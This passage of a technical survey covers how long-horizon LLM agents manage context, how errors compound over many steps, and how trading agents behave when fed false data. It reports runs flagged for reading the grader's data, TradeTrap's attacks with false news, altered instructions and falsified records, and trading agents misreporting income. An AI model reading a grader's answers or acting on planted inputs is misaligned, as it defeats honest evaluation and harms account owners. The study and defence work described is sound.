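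Ruan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 75 LOCA-bench tasks in five sessions of 15, so later tasks began with the history of earlier ones. The model solved 66 tasks with Folio and 54 with ordinary summaries in the same harness. Folio succeeded on 14 tasks where summaries failed, and failed on only 2 where summaries succeeded. The benchmark's check flagged 8 of the Folio runs and 11 of the summary runs for reading the grader's data. The totals include these flagged runs.

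Folio also shortened the context earlier, typically at 242,000 tokens, compared with about 908,000 for the harness with summaries. Some of the 12-task gain may therefore come from working with a shorter context rather than from being able to recover the originals. The agent's own notes added little. When Ruan and colleagues removed Folio's store of findings, the agent solved 65 tasks instead of 66. Removing the tools for reading the originals as well seemed to matter more. In one session of 15 tasks, the number solved fell from 13 to 8, but three of the seven failures were timeouts or technical errors.

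### Filtering data in code before the model reads it

In the remedies above, the harness or the model shortens a long result after the model has read it. The model can instead keep the long result out of its context by writing a short program that calls the tools, since only what the program prints enters the context. To find slow-selling umbrellas, for example, the program could go through every page of the shop's catalogue, compare each item's sales with a threshold and print the five that fall below it.

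This was the only remedy on LOCA-bench that clearly helped all three models, with gains of 9.4 to 13.3 points. It also shortened their runs, from 191,000 to 103,000 tokens for DeepSeek. A loop that goes through every page keeps the agent from stopping after the first 100 products. The size of the gain depends on the harness, however. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0 to 40.0 per cent with Zeng and colleagues' version of the method and to 49.3 per cent with Anthropic's.

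The advantage persists when the model is much stronger. *Context as an Environment* (Lin, Ang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of managing the context with Qwen3.8-Max on LOCA-bench. The figures are percentages of cases solved.

| Design | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Old text removed, with a search tool to recover it | 88.0 | 66.7 |
| Tool calls in code | 89.3 | 85.3 |
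| Tool calls in code, with a searchable record of the session | 89.3 | 86.7 |

At 128K tokens, the four designs were within two cases of each other, but at 256K the designs that used code solved about 15 more cases than the others. The searchable record, the main feature of Lin and colleagues' Scroll system, added at most one case. Nearly all the benefit on these tasks therefore came from filtering results in code.

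A model has to be good at programming to benefit from Scroll. With it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 58.7 per cent of cases at 256K, while a small Qwen model solved 22.7 per cent. Weaker models wrote more programs that failed or stopped before they had enough evidence. Filtering also hides the raw data, so if a program skips items with a missing sales figure, the model cannot tell from the printed list.

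### Keeping an explicit statement of the current state

A history records what happened, and the agent has to work out from it what is true now. Luo and colleagues have the agent maintain a separate statement of the present, which they call a *belief state*. For the shop, it might contain:

- the current situation: 55 umbrellas on the shelf and 20 on order
- the goal: 80 umbrellas in stock
- what the agent still has to find out: whether the 20 will arrive tomorrow
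- what it still has to do: place tonight's order

The agent chooses its next action from this statement instead of from the full history. After each action, it proposes an update, and a separate call to the same model checks the update for contradictions and missing evidence. The system also watches for a lack of progress over the last eight steps, using the score

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

where P is the share of open items that stayed open, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the agent returned to an earlier state. The system calculates P × max(S, R) separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the larger value. If every item stayed open and six of the eight steps achieved nothing, health is at most 0.25. At that level, the system tells the agent to try something different.

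The table gives the percentage of all 525 LOCA-bench cases that were solved. Luo and colleagues adapted the competing methods themselves, which may have disadvantaged some of those methods.

| What the agent works from | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.6 | 69.7 | 62.9 |
| Summary and the latest steps | 49.9 | 70.9 | 65.9 |
| Summaries of completed subgoals | 24.6 | 49.5 | 45.9 |
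| Older steps shortened by predicted relevance | 17.3 | 41.5 | 38.3 |
| Belief state | 56.4 | 74.3 | 70.9 |
| Belief state without the check on updates | 44.6 | 67.4 | 62.7 |
| Belief state without the response to stalling | 48.2 | 69.5 | 65.7 |

The belief state scored 4.6 to 12.8 points higher than the full history. Without the check on updates, it did about as well as the full history or slightly worse. The check matters because the model can write down the current state wrongly and then act on the mistake. Two of the other methods, summarizing completed subgoals and shortening by predicted relevance, scored 17 to 28 points below the full history.

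Maintaining and checking the belief state takes many tokens. On a separate test of finding faults in software systems, the belief state raised Qwen3.7-Plus's accuracy from 24.3 to 38.8 per cent but used 5.06 times as many tokens in total, even though the calls that chose the actions used 20.9 per cent fewer. With the same total number of tokens, the agent with the full history could have attempted each case about five times, but Luo and colleagues did not test whether that would have matched the belief state's accuracy. A harness that computes the state from records, as in the inventory experiments, avoids most of the extra token use, but only where such records exist.

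### Which tool designs shorten the context

For the agent with 50 calls, the design of the tools and harness can change the context length by a factor of 100. The table leaves out instructions and tool definitions, and it assumes that a filtered answer takes 100 tokens and that a single program and its output take 1,000.

| Design | Tokens after 50 calls |
|---|---|
| Keep every result | 110,000 |
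| Keep the last five results | 20,000 |
| Filter each result in code | 15,000 |
| Make all 50 calls in one program | 1,000 |

Tools shorten the context when they return an answer, such as a stock level, a total or a list of matching items, but lengthen it when they return material from which the model must work out the answer. Helper agents can also lengthen it. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate on LOCA-bench fell from 34.0 to 26.7 per cent in a harness that let it start them. It often failed to give the helpers the tools they needed, and their unsuccessful work used up context.

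Removing too much text also creates extra work, because the agent has to fetch it again. In Folio, Ruan and colleagues varied how much history remained after each shortening. In a session of 15 tasks, the agent went back to removed text 144 times when 10,000 tokens remained and 12 times when 70,000 remained. The cost was lowest at 30,000.

A prompt-only agent's context contains no tool requests or definitions, but it can grow just as fast. If the harness adds a 2,000-token sales report every day, the agent has 100,000 tokens of reports after 50 days. Like a tool-using agent, it can then overlook the right figure, use an old one, copy a number wrongly or forget an instruction. The models in AgentLongBench made their mistakes while reading a finished log, without calling any tools. Because a prompt-only agent makes no tool calls, it cannot stop a search too early or repeat a call it has forgotten.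 But if a summary leaves out the supplier's minimum order, it has to guess or do without the figure, whereas a tool-using agent may be able to look it up again.

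## Errors that build up over many steps

Even an agent with a short and accurate context sometimes makes a mistake. An error rate of 1 per cent may be acceptable for a single decision, but in a sequential task one wrong stock figure on the third day can make every later order wrong.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a task has H dependent steps, and the agent carries out each one correctly with probability r, its per-step reliability. Assume for now that the steps are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. It gets the first two steps right with probability r × r, the first three with probability r × r × r, and all of them with probability

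P(success) = rᴴ

With r = 0.99, the agent completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent when r = 0.999. This gain of 0.9 percentage points per step would barely show on a test of single questions, but it more than doubles the success rate over 100 steps.

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, the longest task it can complete with success rate s has H = ln s / ln r steps. For a success rate of 50 per cent, that is 69 steps at r = 0.99 and 693 at r = 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tests can hide rapid growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete.

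The formula holds as long as r is the chance that each step is correct given that every earlier step was correct, so the steps need not be fully independent. An agent's actions after its first mistake cannot change the chance of a run with no mistakes, but they do determine whether the agent recovers and how much damage it does.

Real agents may also be more reliable in some runs than in others. Suppose half of an agent's runs have r = 0.999 and the other half r = 0.981, so the average is still 0.99. Over 100 steps, the more reliable runs succeed 90 per cent of the time and the others 15 per cent. The overall success rate is then 53 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if every run had r = 0.99. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a similar split, with runs either going well or going badly wrong. It treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption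 that experiments have not confirmed as a law.

### Checks, retries and repeated mistakes

Suppose a program checks every step before the next one begins, catches 90 per cent of mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and gives the agent one more try after each mistake it catches. If the agent gets 99 per cent of steps right on each try (r = 0.99), a step stays wrong when the check misses the mistake (0.1 per cent of steps) or when the second try also fails (0.009 per cent). The success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, about the same as for an unchecked agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

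This assumes that the second try is independent of the first. An agent that has mistaken the "on order" field for the "on hand" field may well do it again. If half the retries repeat the original mistake, the success rate is only 58 per cent.

Repeated attempts at whole tasks show how strong such correlations can be. In *The Tool Decathlon*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran agents three times on each of 108 tasks involving everyday and professional software. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded in 38.6 per cent of attempts. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the model would have solved 77 per cent of the tasks at least once and 6 per cent all three times. The actual figures were 51.9 and 20.4 per cent. The failures clustered on particular tasks, so trying again helped less than it would have if the attempts had been independent.

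Checks also help more during a task than at the end. With r = 0.99 and a perfect check only at the end, an agent would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to finish a 1,000-step task correctly. With a perfect check after each step, it would need an average of only about 1,010 steps in total. An agent also cannot restart once it has sent a payment or placed an order.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied step-by-step correction to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model contained the strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new arrangement. The software sampled answers until one led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and all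 the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the error rate falls from one in 100 to about one in 970,000. GPT-4.1 mini, whose error rate was already well below one in 100, made every move correctly with k = 3. It had no tools, so a prompt-only design can also use step-by-step correction.

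Voting fails if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often wrong, so they discarded them instead of repairing them. When they kept such answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Even when they discarded them, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

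The puzzle suits this method because the prompt supplies the strategy and each step has one correct move. If the shop's agent proposes ordering 25 umbrellas in one sample and 27 in another, both may be reasonable. Every sample may also contain the same bad order if the agent has misjudged customer demand.

### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's own mistakes make it less reliable. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. To rule out failures of planning and recall, they used the words to supply the plan and the dictionary to supply the knowledge the model needed.

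Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried forward in the sum do not explain this decline.

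To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start because of the longer context, while the largest models, with over 200 billion weights, stayed almost perfect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

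By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Their training rewarded correct results, which may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The harness also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, and they did not refer back to their old answers. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well, because the checks used up context and introduced new mistakes.

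Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80 per cent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These are models from 2025, and a few lines of code would calculate the sum exactly.

In real tasks, mistakes also come in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents that wrote software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and the software and terminal runs had labels for every step. The table shows how often a step was wrong.

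| Work | After a correct step | After a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Terminal tasks | 5.3% | 58.1% |

This pattern does not prove self-conditioning, because hard tasks produce more mistakes at every stage, and a false belief about a file will lead an agent to take several wrong steps. The experiment by Sinha and colleagues gives better evidence of cause, since it changed only the history, but its task was artificial.

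After a first mistake, only 30.5 per cent of the agents' runs succeeded. The rate depended heavily on feedback from the environment. Agents working on software failed to notice 76 per cent of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72 per cent of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents working in the terminal usually noticed a mistake but solved the task only 19 per cent of the time, because they lacked a way to confirm the fix.

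In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) counted individual errors instead of finished tasks and found more recovery. Agents corrected 52 per cent of their errors themselves (725 of 1,403), often within a few steps. The rate was about 55 per cent for agents operating a computer through its screen and 33 per cent for a GPT-5 agent using websites. If the agent with r = 0.99 repaired 52 per cent of its mistakes before they did harm, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37 to about 62 per cent. The rᴴ formula is therefore too pessimistic for tasks where agents can see and undo their mistakes.

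### MD5 through 196 tool calls

An agent that hands every calculation to a tool still has to pass the results from one call to the next. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this with MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a 32-character string called a digest. Changing one bit during the calculation changes the digest completely, so a model cannot get the right answer by guessing.

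The algorithm keeps four numbers, a, b, c and d, each up to ten digits long, and updates them in 64 rounds. The agent, a model called gpt-oss-120b, had to make 196 calls:

1. Two calls prepare the message and return the starting values of the four numbers.
2. In each round, one call looks up that round's constants, a second combines b, c and d, and a third mixes the result with part of the message to produce a new value for b.
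3. After each round, the model itself rearranges the numbers, so that (a, b, c, d) becomes (d, new b, b, c).
4. Two final calls add the starting values and convert the result into the digest.

The tools did all the arithmetic exactly. The model had to choose the next call, copy the right numbers into it and keep the four numbers in order.

With the provider that worked best, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of those digests (62 per cent) were correct. That rate would correspond to a reliability of about 99.75 per cent per call. But another 71 sessions never produced a digest, so only 20 per cent of all 105 sessions ended with the right answer. Some of the 71 were development runs that the experimenters stopped, so the true rate is between 20 and 62 per cent. The experiment shows that a model can complete a long sequence of exact steps, but this agent was far from reliable.

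Because the correct value at every step is known, Pai and Xian could find where each run went wrong. The most common new error was rearranging the four numbers incorrectly, after which the tools computed correctly with the wrong numbers. Other runs skipped or repeated calls, or finished early, in one case after 172 calls. Seven runs jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of them succeeded.

The model did much better when the harness kept its written reasoning in the context between calls. When the harness left the reasoning out, runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Putting the same text in the model's ordinary messages did not help, so missing information alone does not explain the failures. The model may depend on having its reasoning in the format used during training.

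In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the exact tools. It calculated each result three times, and the harness took the majority answer. Voting removed most of the arithmetic mistakes, but a run in which the first model had mixed up the four numbers still failed even when all the arithmetic was corrected. A better-designed tool could have stored those numbers itself or run all 64 rounds in one call. The experimenters left that work to the model as part of the test.

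### Is the cause the number of steps or the length of the context?

In most tasks, each step adds text, so the number of steps and the length of the text grow together. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tried to separate the two with tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of transactions. It presented the same operations in three ways and measured how much the odds of success fell each time the number of operations doubled.

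| Presentation | Fall in the odds of success per doubling |
|---|---|
| One operation per turn, full history | 36% |
| One operation per turn, recent history and a carried-forward state | 50% |
| All operations in one prompt | 33% |

Shortening the history made the decline steeper, which the study presents as evidence that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context. But the shortened history also contained less information, so a model that made a mistake in the state it carried forward could no longer use the earlier history to correct it. The nine models were also mainly old or small, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and a Llama model with about 1 billion weights.

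By contrast, when Sinha and colleagues kept only the latest turns of their addition task, accuracy improved, because the model needed only its latest total and the shorter history contained fewer of its old mistakes. So a shorter history can help or harm, depending on whether it keeps the information needed for the next step.

The Towers of Hanoi experiment gives the clearest evidence that individual steps need not become less reliable as a task gets longer. Each call to the model received a short, complete description of the current state, and the error rate per step stayed about the same as the puzzle grew. Later steps were no harder than early ones, though more steps still gave more chances for a mistake.

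When a model works through a long problem in its own reasoning, the steps seem to get harder as it goes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, model the error rate at step d as ε₀ + gd, where ε₀ is the starting rate and g is the increase per step. In their example for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free run then falls to one half after 22 steps, compared with 34 at a constant 2 per cent. They fitted the formula to overall accuracy at different depths and did not measure each step directly, so the fit does not show what causes the rise.

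The kind of text in the context can matter more than its length. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write its position in the sequence (a counter that went up by one each time), copy a code and add two numbers. In 20 runs without added text, the model made no counter errors in 8,000 steps.

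Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. Length alone cannot explain these failures, because the added text made the prompt only about 14 per cent longer at step 100, and the undisturbed runs reached much longer contexts without any counter errors. Adding a list of codes the model had already seen helped it recognise repeated records, but also caused counter errors in every run.

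After an error, the counter usually stayed wrong. When Serval added 10 to it in the model's own history, all 20 runs continued from the false value. A reminder of the true value before every later record returned all 20 to the correct count within two steps. In another test of 200 steps, irrelevant text caused counter errors in 15 of 20 runs. No runs failed when the correct value followed that text each time, but 19 failed when neutral text of the same length followed it instead. A single reminder after the first error often corrected the counter only temporarily.

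These results come from one small model and a very simple counter, and the reminders were always correct. Still, they fit the other experiments, in which reliability depended on whether the model had the correct current values in its context. In the Tool Decathlon, tasks that took the most turns were not clearly harder than those of medium length, but most models did worse when a tool returned a very long result.

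### What tools stop and what they pass on

A tool can stop an error from building up if it replaces a value the model would otherwise carry forward, or checks a result before the next step uses it. A stock lookup gives the shop's agent a fresh figure each day, so yesterday's arithmetic mistake does not affect today's order. A program can reject an order for 2,500 umbrellas when the limit is 250. The agent does not have to request either step. For a prompt-only agent, the harness can add the stock figure to the context and check the order before placing it.

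Li and colleagues found no significant link between how often a model's tool calls produced errors during execution and how often it completed the task. They suggest that error messages sometimes helped models understand the tool and correct the next call. For most models, however, runs with a tool error were less successful than runs without one.

Tools pass on mistakes that look like valid requests. If an agent orders 75 umbrellas instead of 25, the ordering system may accept the order and report success. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,074 runs in which an agent declared a planning task finished. In 393 of them, the plan contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved. The confirmation was accurate, but it meant only that the tool had stored the value.

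Removing such mistakes from an agent's history to limit self-conditioning can lead to more errors if the mistakes remain in the plan. Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents after they had saved a wrong value, edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured the share of the next few plan entries that ended up correct. The share fell from 50 to 44 per cent when they rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the right value but left the wrong one in the plan. A note that truthfully described the mistake and gave the right value raised it to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a neutral note. A harness that cleans up the history therefore has to correct the plan as well.

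Checking for errors also helps only if the agents then correct them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

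General-purpose models are not yet good at finding the step that needs correcting. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to locate the first mistake in a run. The best found it in 26.8 per cent of software runs and 32.3 per cent of terminal runs. The researchers also trained a model for this purpose, Scout, which has 4 billion weights and did better. When Scout chose the most promising of several attempts at each task, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. This works only if the agent can make several attempts without lasting effects, for example on a copy of the system. It would not work for an agent that places real orders for a shop.

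## False data and false records in trading agents

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still lose money if a tool gives it a false price or a false record of what it owns. The effect is easy to see in trading because every decision changes the value of an account. But a false record can also raise an agent's profit, so the return alone does not measure the harm.

### Measuring return and risk

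Suppose two accounts start with $1,000 each and end the next four days with these values:

| Account | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,020 | $1,010 | $1,030 | $1,040 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,200 | $900 | $1,050 | $1,100 |

Four measures describe them:

- *Total return* is the change in value divided by the starting value. It is 4 per cent for A and 10 per cent for B.
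- *Volatility* is the standard deviation of the returns, or how widely they spread around their average. The daily figure is 1.4 per cent for A and 20.5 per cent for B. Analysts usually convert it to a yearly figure by multiplying by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days.
- *Maximum drawdown* is the largest fall from an earlier high. A fell from $1,020 to $1,010, or 1 per cent, and B fell from $1,200 to $900, or 25 per cent.
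- *Position concentration* is the share of the account in its largest single holding. If A divides its money equally among ten stocks, its concentration is 10 per cent.

If B has 80 per cent of its money in one stock, a 10 per cent rise or fall in that stock changes the value of its account by 8 per cent. For A, the same move in one of its stocks changes the value by 1 per cent. When the stock happens to rise, B earns more because it took more risk.

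*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Its simulated-money account returned 34.5 per cent between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 14.4 per cent. The account's maximum drawdown was 26.8 per cent, against the fund's 6.3 per cent, and its *Sharpe ratio* (average return divided by volatility) was lower than the fund's. The account followed fixed rules, with no live decisions by a language model, so its return does not measure how well models trade.

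### One month of trading with false information

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested an *adaptive* trading agent, which chose its own tools, and a *procedural* one, which ran a fixed pipeline of analysis, decision and execution. Each started with $5,000 and traded about 100 Nasdaq stocks at historical prices from October 2025. The simulation did not include trading costs.

The experimenters introduced one disturbance at a time. They gave the agents false news, altered their instructions, added false trades to their stored records, or gave them a false view of their current holdings. The table shows total returns in per cent.

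| Disturbance | Adaptive, undisturbed | Adaptive, disturbed | Procedural, undisturbed | Procedural, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59 (with genuine news) | 5.26 | No matching run | 5.83 |
| Altered instructions | 7.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| False past trades | 7.81 | 1.88 | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| False view of holdings | 7.81 | 9.83 | 0.91 | −61.02 |

Genuine news raised the adaptive agent's return from 7.81 to 11.59 per cent, but it also raised the volatility from 13.70 to 30.19 per cent and the maximum drawdown from 2.33 to 4.67 per cent. The Sharpe ratio fell from 5.72 to 4.34, so the extra return was small for the extra risk. At one point the agent had 79.66 per cent of its account in a single stock. False news cut the return to 5.26 per cent, and the largest position was still 77.13 per cent of the account.

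With altered instructions, the adaptive agent made 391 trades instead of 47. Real trading costs would have reduced its 0.89 per cent return further.

The false view of holdings had opposite effects on the two agents. The adaptive agent was always shown as owning none of one stock, so it kept buying more. The market was rising, and the agent's return went up from 7.81 to 9.83 per cent, which would look like an improvement if judged by return alone. But its volatility also rose, from 13.70 to 20.05 per cent, and its largest position grew from 39.17 to 63.09 per cent of the account.

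The procedural agent always saw that it still owned shares, so it kept selling them. The simulation allowed *short selling*, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. A short seller loses money when the price rises, with no upper limit on the loss. The agent's positions averaged 646.86 per cent of its account. At that size, a 10 per cent rise in the price of the shares it had sold would cost about 65 per cent of the account. The agent ended the month with about $1,900 of its $5,000, after a maximum drawdown of 91.97 per cent.

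Yan and colleagues still report a Sharpe ratio of 1.98 for this run. The ratio uses the average daily return, which can be positive even when the account has made a large loss. For example, an account that loses 90 per cent one day and gains 200 per cent the next has an average daily return of +55 per cent, but it has lost 70 per cent of its money.

### Shares the agent had already sold

In another test, Yan and colleagues gave the adaptive agent false prices for several days. On 22 October it received prices of $200 for Microsoft and $100 for Apple, each down about 60 per cent, and bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day it received prices of about $520 and $258, sold everything and recorded $5,667.75 in cash. On 24 October it listed the nine Apple shares as if it still owned them, valued them at $2,336.22 and decided to hold them.

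Yan and colleagues call this a hallucination caused by the rapid price changes. But according to their log for that day, the input indicated that the agent had kept some of its holdings. The agent may have relied on this false input rather than forgotten its own sale. In either case, its plan for the day depended on shares it did not have.

Agents can also get facts wrong about their own accounts without any interference. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two groups of trading agents that members of the public had set up. In the second group, which mostly traded with simulated money, some agents reported income from a type of payment that the simulation did not include. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later. Barton and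 colleagues therefore calculate profits from completed trades rather than from the agents' reports.

### What the comparison can show

TradeTrap compares an agent that chooses its tools freely with one that follows a fixed pipeline. Both agents use a language model and receive market data, so the experiment does not test the effect of having outside data. A prompt-only agent could make the same mistakes if its harness included the false holdings in the prompt.

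The experimenters told one agent that it owned nothing and the other that it owned shares it had already sold, so the gap between a 9.83 per cent gain and a 61.02 per cent loss does not show that a fixed pipeline is more dangerous. Cash appears to have limited the first agent's purchases, since its investments averaged 87.62 per cent of the account. Nothing comparable limited the second agent's short position. A fair test would give both agents the same false figure and the same permission to sell short, in both rising and falling markets.

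In the false-news test, the adaptive agent ran with no news, genuine news and false news, but the procedural agent's only reported run with news used false news. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83 per cent return as close to its undisturbed result, although they report that result as 0.91 or 0.99 per cent in other tables. Without a run on genuine news, readers cannot tell whether the false stories reduced the procedural agent's return, or by how much.

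The procedural agent also had less money at risk. In its undisturbed run it invested about 21 per cent of its account on average, compared with 75 per cent for the adaptive agent, so most disturbances would move its return less. This explains at most part of the difference. Altered instructions reduced the procedural agent's return by 0.34 percentage points. Scaled up to the adaptive agent's level of investment, that would be about 1.2 points, still well below the adaptive agent's loss of 6.92 points.

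All these comparisons appear to rest on single runs. Yan and colleagues report no repeats, and the undisturbed procedural agent has a volatility of 9.29 per cent in one table and 5.70 per cent in another. In Wang's benchmark, runs with different seeds differed by an average of 5.2 points, but those runs lasted most of a year. The gap would probably be smaller over one month, though chance could still account for part of the effect of news in TradeTrap.

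Nobody appears to have published a replication, but the 61.02 per cent loss is easier to believe than the smaller differences. It is far larger than normal variation between runs, and it has a clear mechanism: an agent that can sell short and never sees its holdings fall will keep selling.

### Repeated tests of false news

Wang tested the value of news to prompt-only agents by having two models trade three periods of the US market with three seeds each, which gave 18 pairs of runs for every change. Without headlines, the agents earned 0.3 points less on average (95 per cent interval from 3.4 less to 2.7 more). With headlines about the wrong company, they earned 2.2 points less (interval from 5.3 less to 1.1 more).

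Neither result supports the large benefit from genuine news seen in TradeTrap, although the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate effect. The wrong-company headlines were also ordinary news, whereas TradeTrap's false stories described market crises and technological breakthroughs, which could lead an agent to make larger trades.

A dramatic headline can strongly affect a single decision. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), three models received a snapshot of a stock in which they held 300 shares. When the snapshot included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares. The models had no tools, so they could not look for a second report, but they could have held the shares.

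Wang and Saxena also tested the agents on hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2013, hackers used a news agency's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House that had injured Barack Obama. Given the original post, Gemini sold in 28 per cent of cases, and most of its other replies identified the post as a hoax. When the experimenters replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", Gemini sold in 96 per cent of cases. It probably identified the original because the hoax was in its training data, which would not help with a new hoax. GPT-5.6 Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on this post and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually because the reports were unconfirmed.

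### Checking holdings against the broker

The broker's record is the best evidence of what an agent owns. *Reconciliation* means comparing that record with the agent's own. The harness can do it in code before each decision:

1. It asks the broker for the current holdings, cash and unfinished orders.
2. It calculates what the holdings should be, starting from the last figure it confirmed and adding or subtracting every completed trade since then.
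3. If the two figures agree, it puts them in the context. If they differ, it blocks new orders in that stock until the software or a person has found the reason.

Suppose the agent owned no shares yesterday and has since bought ten. If its tool reports zero today, the harness finds a ten-share difference and blocks the next purchase. In TradeTrap's test of false holdings, a separate log recorded every trade correctly, so this check would have caught the mismatch at the first affected decision. Yan and colleagues recommend verifying the agent's records but did not measure how much that would help.

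The broker's record can be late, which led one agent in the LiveMACE trial to repeat its orders. A harness that treats every missing confirmation as a failed order would make the same mistake. *Vibe-Trading* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system that distinguishes accepted, rejected and unresolved orders. If no reply arrives, the order is unresolved, and the software must check the broker's records before resending it. For one broker, the software also saves an identifier before submitting the order so that it can match the order later.

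Wu and colleagues ran 250 tests of Vibe-Trading's boundaries and 812 tests of its subsystems, and all passed. Seventy-four of the boundary tests covered orders, including cases in which the software had lost its permission to trade or had to recover an order. The tests used simulated brokers and had no network access. The results show that the software follows its rules in the cases its designers chose, but Wu and colleagues did not measure trading returns or losses avoided.

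A number can also be real but come from the wrong record. Wu and colleagues tested this with 24 claims about the results of two simulated strategies. Eight claims were correct, eight gave the other strategy's figure and eight gave an invented figure. Vibe-Trading accepted only the eight correct claims. A simpler check, which only searched for the number anywhere in the results, accepted all eight claims that gave the other strategy's figure. A similar check in a trading agent could confirm that someone owns 40 shares when the shares are in another person's account.

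Strict checks can also hold back correct answers. A DeepSeek model using Vibe-Trading calculated and saved the right financial results in all four trials. The system released one complete answer, removed figures from two others because it could not verify them, and declined to confirm the results in the fourth.

### Checking prices and news

A second source can expose a false price. When the adaptive agent in TradeTrap received a price of $100 for Apple, an independent price feed would have shown a much higher figure. The harness can compare two feeds before each order and block the trade if they differ by more than a set amount. A large price move alone should not block a trade, because real prices sometimes fall sharply.

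The two sources have to be independent. In TradeTrap, false social-media posts supported the false prices, so an agent that compared the two would have found that they agreed. Xia and colleagues point out that independent sources often do not exist for trading signals that lose their value quickly, and that fact-checking currently takes seconds, which is too slow for trades made in milliseconds. The delay matters much less for an agent that trades once a day.

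Wang and Saxena used a simulated market to measure how requiring a second source changes the effect of a false headline. They gave each agent 300 shares and had it trade with the probabilities they had measured for the real models. They ran each condition 50 times with different random seeds. With 400 agents and no safeguards, one false headline made the price fall an average of about 9.6 per cent below the stock's true value. When the agents needed a second source before acting on the headline, the fall was 0.1 per cent, the same as in a market without agents.

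This result assumes that the second source never repeats the false story. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed (the price fell by at least 5 per cent) in 88 per cent of runs. The check also had no effect when another trader's large sale pushed the price down, because the agents were then reacting to a real fall.

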